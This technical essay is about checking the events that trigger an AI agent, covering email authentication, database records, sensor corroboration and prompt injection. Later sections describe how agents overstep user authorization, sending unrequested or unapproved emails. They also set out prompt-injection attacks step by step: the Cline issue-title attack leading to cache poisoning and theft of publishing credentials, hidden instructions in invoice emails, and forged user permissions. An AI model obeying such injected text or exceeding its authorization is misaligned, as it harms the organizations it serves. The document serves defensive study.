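A fraudulent email can pass all three checks in at least two ways. A thief can steal the password to the supplier's mailbox and send the new bank details from there. The supplier's own server delivers and signs the message, and the "From" line matches. The checks correctly confirm that the message came from arcticparts.example, but they don't establish that the supplier authorized it. An attacker can also register arctic-parts.example, with a hyphen, and publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it. The checks then correctly confirm that the message came from that domain, which has no connection to the supplier.

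DMARC was not designed to solve either problem. Herr and Levine exclude from its scope similar-looking domains, misleading display names, the content of messages, and the authentication of anything other than domains. They add that a pass does not indicate anything about the value of the message. Software can detect lookalike domains fairly well by comparing the sender's address with the one on file, which can reveal an added hyphen that a bookkeeper might miss. This comparison doesn't help with a hijacked mailbox, because the address is correct.

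The attackers in an April 2025 case went further, needing neither a stolen password nor a lookalike of Google's domain. *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack*, published by EasyDMARC, a company that sells email security, reconstructs the attack. The attackers opened a Google account under their own domain and created an app whose name was a paragraph of text with links. When they gave the app access to the account, Google sent them a routine security alert that quoted the app's name. The alert was genuine and had Google's DKIM signature. They forwarded it to their victims, to whom it looked like a notice from Google about a subpoena.

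Forwarding left the signed parts of the message unchanged, so the DKIM signature remained valid. The signature and the "From" address both belonged to Google's domain, so the message also passed DMARC. SPF passed only for the forwarding service's domain, but DMARC needs only DKIM or SPF to pass for the "From" domain, not both. Apostol (2025) reports in *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit* that Google at first declined to fix the weakness and later agreed to. According to EasyDMARC, Google has since restricted which app names people can use.

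In webhook terms, this was a replay, and a five-minute window might have stopped it. Email has no such window by default. The expiry time in a DKIM signature is optional, and a short one would cause problems for legitimate mail, which may wait in a queue for hours or pass through a forwarding service.

### Database changes

When the second supplier's status changes to "approved", the agent may learn of it from a change feed, a stream of notifications that the database produces as its tables change. The feed typically reports the table, the row, the time, the new values and often the old ones, but it may leave out who made the change. PostgreSQL's standard replication stream, for example, doesn't include the user's name, and neither do the change tables in Microsoft's SQL Server. Their designers wanted to keep copies of the data up to date, which doesn't require recording who approved a supplier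 or why.

Adding the database user's name to the feed often wouldn't help much. In many companies the staff use a web application that connects to the database under a single account. The feed would then show "webapp" for every change, whether the finance manager or a trainee made it.

A table can have extra columns, such as "updated_by" and "updated_at", that record who changed a row and when. How far the agent can rely on them depends on what fills them in. If the application does, anyone who can write to the table directly can enter any name. A database trigger is harder to bypass, but it has to record the right name. MySQL triggers run with the rights of whoever defined them, so inside a trigger CURRENT_USER() returns the definer's account, while USER() returns the account that connected. If the database administrator defined the trigger, one that records CURRENT_USER() would attribute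 every approval to the administrator. Where all staff share one database account, the application must also pass on the name of the person who is logged in, and the record is then no more reliable than the application's login.

Another weakness of a single "updated_by" column is that the next change overwrites it. If the finance manager approves the supplier at ten and a clerk corrects the postcode at eleven, the row will show an approved supplier and the clerk's name. An agent that then reads the row could wrongly conclude that the clerk approved the supplier, or that nobody with the right to approve it did. It is better to record the approver, the time and the reason in a separate history table, where the application can add rows but cannot change existing ones.

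Database administrators can usually edit the history as well, but a signed record offers some protection against them. The finance manager's device signs a short statement with a private key that stays on the device. The agent's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and any later service, such as the one that makes the payment, can do the same. The statement should name the supplier and the bank account, or else someone could copy the signature into another supplier's row or change the account after the approval. It also needs a date or a version number, because an administrator could otherwise restore an old approval that the manager has since withdrawn. For a warehouse with a few dozen suppliers, signing may not be worth the effort, especially if the alternative is to call the manager. It makes more sense where many people or programs can write to the same table.

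Neither the columns nor the signature can prove that the manager looked at the supplier's papers. If another program made the change, the record will correctly show that, even if the details came from a stranger's email.

### A genuine sender with a stranger's text

A valid signature shows which system sent a message, but it doesn't show that the author of the text has any right to command the agent. When someone opens an issue in a public project on GitHub, GitHub can send a signed webhook containing the issue's text, and the signature is valid even if a stranger wrote the issue. The Google alert worked in the same way.

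Some messages identify the person who sent them. The signed body in Slack's example includes the workspace, the channel, the command and the user who issued it. If the warehouse trusts Slack to identify its users correctly, the agent's software can look that user up in the principal's list of people who may order stock. Without that list, the user's name doesn't help determine what the agent may do. Even a correctly identified user may be the wrong person to check, since the employee who starts an agent by adding an emoji to a thread often didn't write the thread.

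Nylas, which sells software for connecting agents to mailboxes, handles the two questions separately. In its recommended workflow, a signed webhook reports a new email, and code checks the signature. The agent then looks at the message's metadata, reads the body only if necessary, and treats it as untrusted. Fixed rules outside the prompt limit what the agent may send. If the warehouse used this service and a stranger emailed a request to pay every open invoice into a new account, the notification of that email would have a valid tag, a fresh timestamp and an identifier the server had never seen.

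## Checking that the event took place

A reading from the freezer probe can carry a valid signature and still be wrong. The probe may have drifted out of calibration, its cable may be loose, or someone may be warming it by hand. The sender checks pass in all three cases because the reading did come from the probe. To learn whether the freezer has warmed up, the agent needs corroboration, meaning support from a source that doesn't fail in the same ways as the probe.

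*Checking is Believing* (2018), a paper on attacks against software that controls physical equipment, describes how a monitoring program can check a reported event by repeating the measurement, comparing it with other sensors nearby, or comparing it with what is physically possible. Reading the freezer probe again might expose a program that had altered the first reading, but a loose cable will probably produce the same wrong reading twice. A second probe on its own cable would be a better check. Physical limits can rule out extreme readings, such as one implying that a freezer full of fish thawed in a minute.

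### Forty-eight sensors in an office

Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes*, tested how well nearby sensors can confirm an event. In an office where four people worked, they installed 48 sensors for light, sound level, vibration, air pressure, temperature, power use and more. Over two weeks they recorded 2,773 events of 22 types, such as a door opening, a fan starting or a radiator turning off. Their system, Peeves, learns the trace that each type of event leaves on the sensors:

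1. It finds the period in which each sensor responds. When the office door closes, the light changes mostly beforehand, while a vibration sensor responds in the four seconds afterwards.
2. It subtracts the sensor's level just before that period, so that slow changes such as the weather's effect on air pressure drop out. It then computes five statistics, including the mean and the maximum.
3. It scores each statistic F by how much of the uncertainty about the event E it removes, which is (H(E) − H(E|F)) / H(E). Here H(E) is the uncertainty at the start and H(E|F) is what remains for someone who knows F. Peeves keeps the statistics that score above 40%.
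4. It trains a classifier on these statistics to separate moments with the event from moments without it.
5. When a notification arrives, the classifier scores the sensor data from around that time, and Peeves rejects the notification if the score is too low.

Peeves classified nine event types perfectly. For 15 types, including those nine, it caught more than 99.9% of spoofed events without rejecting a genuine one. The other types varied a great deal, as these results from the test half of the data show:

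| Event | Genuine events | Genuine events rejected when Peeves catches 99.9% of spoofed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 179 | 0 |
| Fridge opened | 28 | 0 |
| Radiator turned on | 19 | 1 |
| Window closed | 24 | 8 |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 15 |
| Radiator turned off | 21 | 21 |

The fridge result looks encouraging for the warehouse, but it rests on only 28 openings. A system that wrongly rejected 10% of genuine openings would still have about a one in twenty chance of accepting all 28. The radiator result is more worrying. At the setting where both kinds of error are equally common, Peeves was wrong about "radiator off" 49% of the time, which is about as bad as random guessing. This is probably because a radiator cools gradually and leaves no sudden trace. The temperature in a freezer with a dead compressor also changes gradually.

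Learning a trace also requires examples, and a freezer may fail only once in several years. In *Towards Detecting IoT Event Spoofing Attacks Using Time-Series Classification*, Maroof, Batista and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same recordings by comparing the shapes of whole signals. Their method stretches or compresses a signal in time, so a slower version of the same pattern still matches. It reached similar accuracy with 100 to 500 times less training data. It still needs some examples of each event, so somebody at the warehouse might have to let an empty freezer warm up on purpose.

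Birnbach and colleagues assumed that the attacker could watch the verifying sensors' live data and wait for a good moment, but could not alter that data or take over the hub that collects it. With Peeves set to catch 99% of spoofed events, an attacker who picked random moments succeeded 1% of the time. One who waited about eight minutes for a promising moment could get a false "fridge closed" event accepted 56% of the time. Waiting would not help the attacker if Peeves were set to catch every spoofed event.

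*Haunted house* (2022), by the same researchers, considers an attacker who can also rewrite sensor data as it comes in. A single classifier proved vulnerable to this, and the researchers proposed a more secure way of combining the sensors. They also studied masking, in which the attacker suppresses the notification of a real event. Peeves had checked only the notifications it received, so it could not detect a missing one. To detect masking, a system has to monitor the sensors all the time. For 11 of the 22 event types, the researchers' system caught most masking attacks without any false alarms.

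### Events that leave the same trace

An attacker can fool such a system without touching the verifying sensors at all. Ozmen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*, describe three ways to exploit real events that happen to produce the right readings:

- A television adds light and sound to a room, while a lamp adds only light. When someone turns on the television, the attacker reports that the lamp came on, and the light sensor seems to confirm it. If the home has a rule that unlocks the patio door when the lamp comes on, the door unlocks.
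- An air conditioner and an oven push a temperature sensor in opposite directions. When both are on, the sensor may show little change, so the attacker can suppress the oven's notification without raising suspicion.
- A computer monitor and a lamp can affect the same light sensor in much the same way. The attacker suppresses the report that the monitor came on and sends one about the lamp instead.

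The researchers tried these attacks in a studio apartment and a mock patient room, with 12 devices and 16 sensors between them. They tested two verification systems, Peeves and the rule-based HAWatcher, each of which had learned 12 traces. The attacks worked on eight traces in Peeves and nine in HAWatcher, or 71% overall. The Peeves result comes from a reimplementation that kept statistics scoring above 20% instead of 40%, because it could not learn some events at the original threshold. The lower threshold may have made Peeves easier to fool.

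The first repair gives the software rules for what sensors should read when several events happen together. In the patient room, the fan and the television together were loud enough to pass for the alarm. The new rule requires a higher sound level when all three are on than when any two are, so a fake report of the alarm no longer matches the sound reading. This stopped 64% of the attacks on HAWatcher and 40% of those on Peeves. Moving a few sensors, so that each event had at least one sensor that could single it out, stopped the rest. The distance between sensor and device wasn't all that mattered, because a sound sensor on the wrong side of the door lock also picked up the toaster. The repaired systems still assume that their sensors are trustworthy, and somebody has to repeat the analysis after adding a device.

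In the warehouse, an open freezer door and a dead compressor both warm the air around the probe. The compressor's power meter can distinguish them, because an open door makes the compressor work harder, as Birnbach and colleagues saw with the office fridge, while a dead compressor draws little or no power.

### Two out of three

A vote is a simpler form of corroboration. Suppose three probes each report whether the freezer is above −10 °C, and the agent's software goes with the majority. Each probe is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if exactly two probes are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

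P(exactly two wrong) = 3p²(1 − p)

P(all three wrong) = p³

P(vote wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at 0.01, a single probe would mislead the agent once in 100 checks, and the vote would mislead it about once in 3,400.

Real probes seldom fail independently. Three from the same box may have the same calibration error, and ice can build up on all of them in a humid week. Suppose that a tenth of each probe's errors come from a shared cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, which leaves each probe with a probability of 0.009 of failing by itself:

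P(vote wrong) ≈ 0.001 + 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³ ≈ 0.0012

The vote is now wrong four times as often, and the shared cause accounts for about four fifths of its errors. Adding more probes of the same kind hardly helps. A majority of five would still be wrong with a probability of just over 0.001, and no number of probes could bring it below 0.001. Replacing one probe with a different kind of instrument would probably help more, because the shared cause might not affect it.

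The calculation stops being useful once there is an attacker, because an attacker's false readings are neither random nor independent. If the probes send unsigned readings over the warehouse's wireless network, someone who controls the network can set all three to −5 °C, and two would be enough to win the vote. *Ensuring the resilience of wireless sensor networks to malicious data injections*, a doctoral thesis, explains that false readings are especially hard to detect when several compromised sensors send consistent readings. Three forged readings that match may look more convincing than three genuine ones that differ by a degree or two.

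If each probe signed its own readings, an attacker who controlled only the network could no longer forge them. Signatures would not help against someone who had taken over the probes or propped the freezer door open. Using different kinds of instrument makes an attack harder but not impossible. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes an attack on a system that estimated its tilt from three sensors. The attackers controlled the estimate by disturbing all three with magnetic fields and sound in a particular order.

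A vote also cannot make up for badly placed probes. If all three are by an open door, their readings will match, but they will show the temperature of the air there, not of the stock. A probe inside a box of frozen goods would respond more slowly but give a better measure of the stock's temperature.

### Finding an independent source

Independence matters just as much when no sensor is involved. Something that looks like a second source may have got its information from the first, as when two news sites carry the same agency report. The warehouse's four notifications all have tempting but weak second sources:

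| Event to confirm | Weak second source | Better second source |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | A call to the phone number in the email | A call to the number already on file |
| The customer paid | The payment provider's own records | The warehouse's bank statement |
| The manager approved the supplier | The change feed, which repeats what the row contains | The manager |
| The freezer warmed up | Another reading from the same probe | A separate probe among the goods |

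A weak source can still rule out some errors. Looking up the payment in the provider's records would expose a forged webhook, but if the provider had credited the wrong customer, its records and its webhook would probably contain the same mistake. Checking the bank statement is slower, since the money may take days to appear there.

### The sensor that the 737 MAX ignored

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS was supposed to act when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, became too high.

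Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that false data from that sensor had activated MCAS. When the pilots corrected the stabilizer with an electric switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they let go. On the Lion Air aircraft, an earlier repair had left a replacement sensor miscalibrated. The pilots should have had a warning that the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

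In the revised software, MCAS switches off when its two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because two sensors are not enough to show which one is wrong. Switching off is acceptable here because the aircraft can normally fly without MCAS, which exists to make the controls feel right in situations that rarely arise. But a freezer controller that switched itself off whenever its probes disagreed could ruin the stock.

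Comparing the sensors would not help if both had the same error, perhaps because one workshop had repeated a mistake. The FAA's other requirements partly cover this case. The repair manual now includes a final independent check of the calibration, and operators had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it has to stop while the pilots still have enough control to counter it. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, pilots can do so with the control column alone.

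### Missiles that nobody had launched

The US missile-warning system of the 1970s was designed to use independent sources. Infrared satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors, and radars on the ground tracked the missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor in infrared, but they are unlikely to also look like a missile on radar. However, the radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites did, in a flight of about half an hour.

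In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated a false alert that began at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and more 18 seconds later. The staff called NORAD, the US-Canadian command that analyzed the warning data, and NORAD had no sign of a launch. The bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones.

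Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the attack shown on the displays followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The staff could check the sensors because the satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each command post as well as to NORAD. The false reports had come only over the line from NORAD.

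A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the false alarm. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack report with zero missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. It did so again on June 6 while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD later gave its test messages a different format. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting them.

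In the false alarm of November 9, 1979, the error entered at an earlier stage. According to the congressional auditor GAO, someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system, which then showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who was about to phone President Carter when the warning turned out to be false. Data that enter a central computer can reach every display connected to it, so checking a second display fed by NORAD would have done little to confirm the attack.

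Opinions differ on how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people checked the data at every step and starting the engines did not commit the bombers to an attack. Five years later, GAO testified to Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two senators did worry that the staff might not have recognized a real attack if a burst of false data had come first. An attacker could similarly send the warehouse false freezer alarms until everyone ignores them.

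### Agents that read sensors

Language-model agents have started to control physical devices, and the developers of their safeguards face the same problem. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) presents Edge Skillguard, a program outside the model that lets a command through only if certain conditions hold, which can include a recent sensor reading. The paper acknowledges that a thief could still meet this condition by holding the resident's stolen phone near the door, relaying the phone's Bluetooth signal, or replaying a camera recording. Each produces a fresh reading from an accepted source while the resident is away. The paper suggests requiring sensors to prove that they are genuine, combining different kinds of evidence, and looking for anomalies in the logs. Proof that a sensor is genuine would not stop the thief with the stolen phone, because the sensor would be genuine and working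 correctly.

A model may also fail to use available evidence. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes cases in which an agent treats an old record or an assumed confirmation as fact, although it could have checked the original. The warehouse agent would make this mistake if it restarted a compressor because of yesterday's log when it could have read the current temperature with one tool call.

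False readings can do harm without containing any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes cases in which an agent mistakes data for a command from cases in which the data distort its judgment, as when fake reviews lead a shopping agent to a bad product. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch a false temperature reading such as "−5 °C".

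Ordinary code should therefore probably collect the readings, check their age and compare them before anything reaches the model. The warehouse could use one probe in the air, another inside a box of frozen goods, and a power meter on the compressor, with at least one of them on a separate network. If the air is at −5 °C, the goods are at −19 °C and the compressor is drawing more power than usual, somebody has probably left the door open. If the goods are warming as well and the compressor is drawing no power, the freezer has very likely failed.

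## When the content of an event gives instructions

A stranger can send an email that passes every check described so far and use it to ask for something they have no right to, such as a list of the warehouse's suppliers. Either the model has to detect that the request is unauthorized, or the software around the model has to make the request harmless.

The danger grows with what the agent can access. GitHub workflows used to run fixed steps such as tests, but Microsoft (2026) describes newer ones where a model decides what to do next, sometimes on a machine that holds cloud credentials and publishing tokens.

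### The Cline issue triager

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a GitHub project. Cline let any GitHub user start the agent's workflow by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title into a prompt and asked Claude for a first response. Cline also gave Claude tools to read and change files, search the web, and run any command on the machine.

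The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, explained how a stranger could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The stranger opens an issue with a title that asks the agent to install a certain package before it continues.
2. Claude installs the package. Installation can run a script from the package, so the stranger's code runs before the model has a chance to inspect it.
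3. The code floods the project's cache, where GitHub keeps files that workflows reuse. Above 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest.
4. The code saves altered files under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow looks for.
5. The nightly workflow loads those files, and the code in them copies the credentials for publishing new versions.

The triage workflow's GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to issues, but this gave little protection because it shared a cache with the release workflow. The nightly credentials could also publish Cline's main releases. Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time.

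Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on January 1, 2026, tried to reach the company three more times, and published it on February 9. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. npm's management page then showed no active tokens, so Cline thought it had finished. On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and forwarded the claim to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials.

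At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It matched the previous release except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that roughly 4,000 systems were affected. Cline's normal releases came with a signed record linking them to their source code, but StepSecurity found that version 2.3.0 had none.

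How the token was stolen is less certain:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could have made the agent run commands | Cline confirms it |
| An attacker could have reached the publishing credentials from there | Cline confirms it |
| Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and someone used the other one on February 17 | Cline confirms it |
| Someone stole that token by way of the triage agent | Outside researchers infer it |
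| The thief got the idea from Khan's tests | Outside researchers infer it |

Most of the evidence for the last two rows comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury found a deleted issue from January 28, twelve days before Khan's disclosure. Its title closely resembled titles Khan had tested on the copy of the project, which was public at the time. The account that opened it was called "glthub-actions", with an l where GitHub has an i. Khan noticed that several nightly releases failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way typical of cache poisoning, but thought it was unclear whether the intruder had got in through the triage agent.

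The dates fit the theory well, but the archive shows only that someone attempted the attack. It doesn't show that the attempt yielded the token used almost three weeks later. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". The Next Web, however, presents the theory as fact.

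The flaw is instructive however the thief got in. It makes sense for a new issue to start triage, since software projects benefit from strangers' bug reports. Triage requires reading the issue, labelling it and perhaps answering, but Cline's agent could run any command. Khan recommended removing its ability to run commands and change files, which would have blocked the second step however Claude interpreted the title. Limiting the trigger to trusted users would also have helped, but it is not a complete safeguard. The Next Web describes a later flaw in the same Claude software that let an attacker edit a trusted user's issue after the workflow had started but before Claude read it.

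### Hidden instructions in email

Scholten and Filar of Sublime, an email security company, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the prompt injections the company saw in real emails were meant to make AI security tools classify a message as harmless. In October, Sublime found a campaign that tried to give an agent a task, and it published its report on October 26. Trent (2026) gives the details in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

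The emails went to financial controllers with an invoice for around $88,000. They imitated a cybersecurity company, included a made-up exchange with the recipient's chief executive or co-founder, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. All of that is ordinary invoice fraud. Each email also contained an instruction, in characters that mail programs do not display, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the recipient's company.

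This request was probably more dangerous because it was modest. It involved no payment and no outside address, so a rule that lets an agent forward mail only within the company would have allowed it. Accounts payable would have received the invoice from the financial controller's real mailbox, and might well have taken that as the controller's approval.

Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an injection and recommended reporting it. The tests don't show whether the campaign worked on any company's agent.

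Even an agent that can only write summaries can do harm, because people act on what they read in them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analyzed by the security company Barracuda, in which hidden text in emails could make an assistant present a phishing message as legitimate or urgent. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. A warehouse employee with full permission to make that change might find the task in the morning summary and carry it out. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

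Barracuda and Trent both recommend removing invisible characters before a model reads the message. Such characters alone do not prove that someone is attacking an agent. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used the same characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognize them. Removing the characters is useful in both cases, but it does not stop instructions or false claims in visible text.

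### Emails that claim permission

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data misses many attacks. The paper gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Nothing in the email is hidden, and the request may be proper. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the department head really approved the refund.

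They analyze such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context, so a patient's test results may go to the doctor but not to the patient's employer. Five things determine which norm applies. If the warehouse agent emails a price list to a supplier, they are:

- the **sender**, who asked for the email
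- the **receiver**, who gets it
- the **subject**, whose information or interests it affects
- the **information type**, here a price list, or more generally the kind of action
- the **transmission principle**, the authority or condition that makes the flow acceptable, such as the manager's consent

Many attacks then amount to falsifying one of the five parameters. Text that imitates a system message misrepresents the sender, and an invented approval misrepresents the transmission principle.

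For their first experiment, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that a policy or an earlier agreement already allowed the user's assistant to act. In the other, it was neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked the agent either only to summarize the mail or to reply to it, so the right action depended on the user's request, not the clause.

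The researchers tested whether two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could distinguish emails with a claim of authority from neutral ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random email with the claim than to a random one without it. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The test is hard because neither version of the emails contained the phrases the detectors were trained to detect. But even a better detector would lack essential information if it were given only the email and not the user's request.

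The researchers also gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injections. The table shows how often each model sent an email:

| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summarize | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
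| Reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim raised the rate by only three or four percentage points. Llama sent an unrequested email about half the time without it, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents overstep under ordinary pressure at least as readily as under attack. The system prompt may have contributed, because it told the agent to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. SecAlign's training evidently didn't teach it to stay within the limits of a request, and it made the model worse at reporting attacks. Neither model obeyed any of 4,300 injections written by people, but when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%.

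In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote attack emails against an assistant that also ran on Sonnet 4.6. The user had not allowed the assistant to send anything. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the fixed emails from the first experiment. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. The assistant then treated the invented permission as the user's own words.

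Few real attackers know the assistant's system prompt and learn from each failure, as this one did. But its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases, and its best emails also worked unchanged on other models.

The third experiment had no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague sent one email with two requests. The user had authorized the first, for example to create a ticket. The second was to write to someone outside the company, which the user had not approved. Many agents did both. The last column shows what happened when the user also stated that external messages needed the user's approval:

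| Model | Fooled by the attack emails | Sent the unapproved message | Sent it despite the stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% | 65% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | Not reported | Not reported |

Sonnet's figure in the first column is the highest partly because the attacker developed its emails against that model. All of these models now have successors, which may do better. The last column is still encouraging, because one sentence from the user removed most of the errors. A warehouse manager who lets the agent handle requests from the loading dock should therefore also state what the agent may not do in response to them.

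An agent's past experience with a sender also helps, though less reliably. In 300 further scenarios, the user allowed the agent to handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that permission. Without history, Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten legitimate requests from the same colleague, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. A triggered agent that starts each run afresh lacks this history unless its software supplies it.

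### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email with new bank details for a supplier arrives from the supplier's real mailbox. The supplier may have written it, or a thief who stole the password may have written exactly the same email. Paying into the new account is right only if the supplier wrote it.

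Let o be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including the results of any checks. If o is the same in both situations, the agent must pay with the same probability p in both:

P(pays the thief | thief wrote the email) = p

P(fails to pay the supplier | supplier wrote the email) = 1 − p

The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that always responds to o in the same way has p = 0 or p = 1, so it is always wrong in one of the two situations. More intelligence would not help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

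The proof is correct, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only if two such situations exist, and the researchers acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If someone calls the supplier at the number already on file, the supplier will confirm the new account in one situation and deny it in the other. The observations then differ, so the theorem no longer applies to that pair. The forged quotations in the second experiment would be even easier to expose. Ordinary code could check the user's sent mail for the quoted message, but the test assistant only had a tool for sending email.

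The theorem also treats the two errors alike, although paying a thief is usually much worse than paying a supplier a day late. It counts the agent as blocking the payment even if the agent is only waiting for the manager to answer a question.

Their more general worry is that an attacker can invent an unlimited variety of situations, while each check covers only some of them. That is true, but a check can apply to a kind of action, whatever story comes with it. If the warehouse always calls before it first pays into a new account, the agent can ignore the attacker's explanation for the account, whether it is a merger, an audit or a bank failure. The number of checks then depends only on how many kinds of action need one.

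This works well for payments, where the decision depends on a few facts that someone can verify. It works less well for an instruction like "handle incoming mail", because whether a friendly reply to a customer reveals too much can depend on facts that nobody has recorded. The impossibility argument is strongest for agents with vague instructions and many possible actions, which are also the agents people would most like to avoid writing rules for.

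### The case for separating instructions from data

Mascellino reports that Barracuda advises always treating external content as data and keeping it separate from instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for their models. Defenders of this view could answer Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in several ways.

Under a strict separation, the email claiming that the department head approved a refund isn't permission, even if the claim is true. The agent should look for the approval where the department head records approvals, or ask. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an agent cut off from external content would ignore legitimate approvals and become less useful. That loss of usefulness is real, but a principal may reasonably accept it for refunds and payments. A principal who doesn't want to can delegate authority to a particular address.

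The attack with forged quotations arguably supports separation. The invented permission was text in an email, so it would have had no authority under OpenAI's rule, whoever seemed to have written it. Sonnet 4.6 failed to track where the words came from. One could conclude that models enforce this boundary unreliably and that software should enforce it instead. The experiments tested detectors and a specially trained model, but not designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, in which software outside the model limits what untrusted text can influence.

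The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separation is justified for simple uses, and one of their proposals is to have a model judge the context while separate software verifies the claims. But they have a strong point about more open-ended work, because an agent that investigates alarms, for example, has to let each alarm influence what it does.

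### Which senders and alerts agents trust

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents trust different sources. Its 120 cases were built around realistic office work in software, finance, healthcare, law and IT operations. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorized Cline release installed. In each case, the attacker could place text in either a skill file (which contains working procedures for the agent), an email that appeared to come from a trusted sender, or a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

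| Model on OpenClaw | All attacks | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
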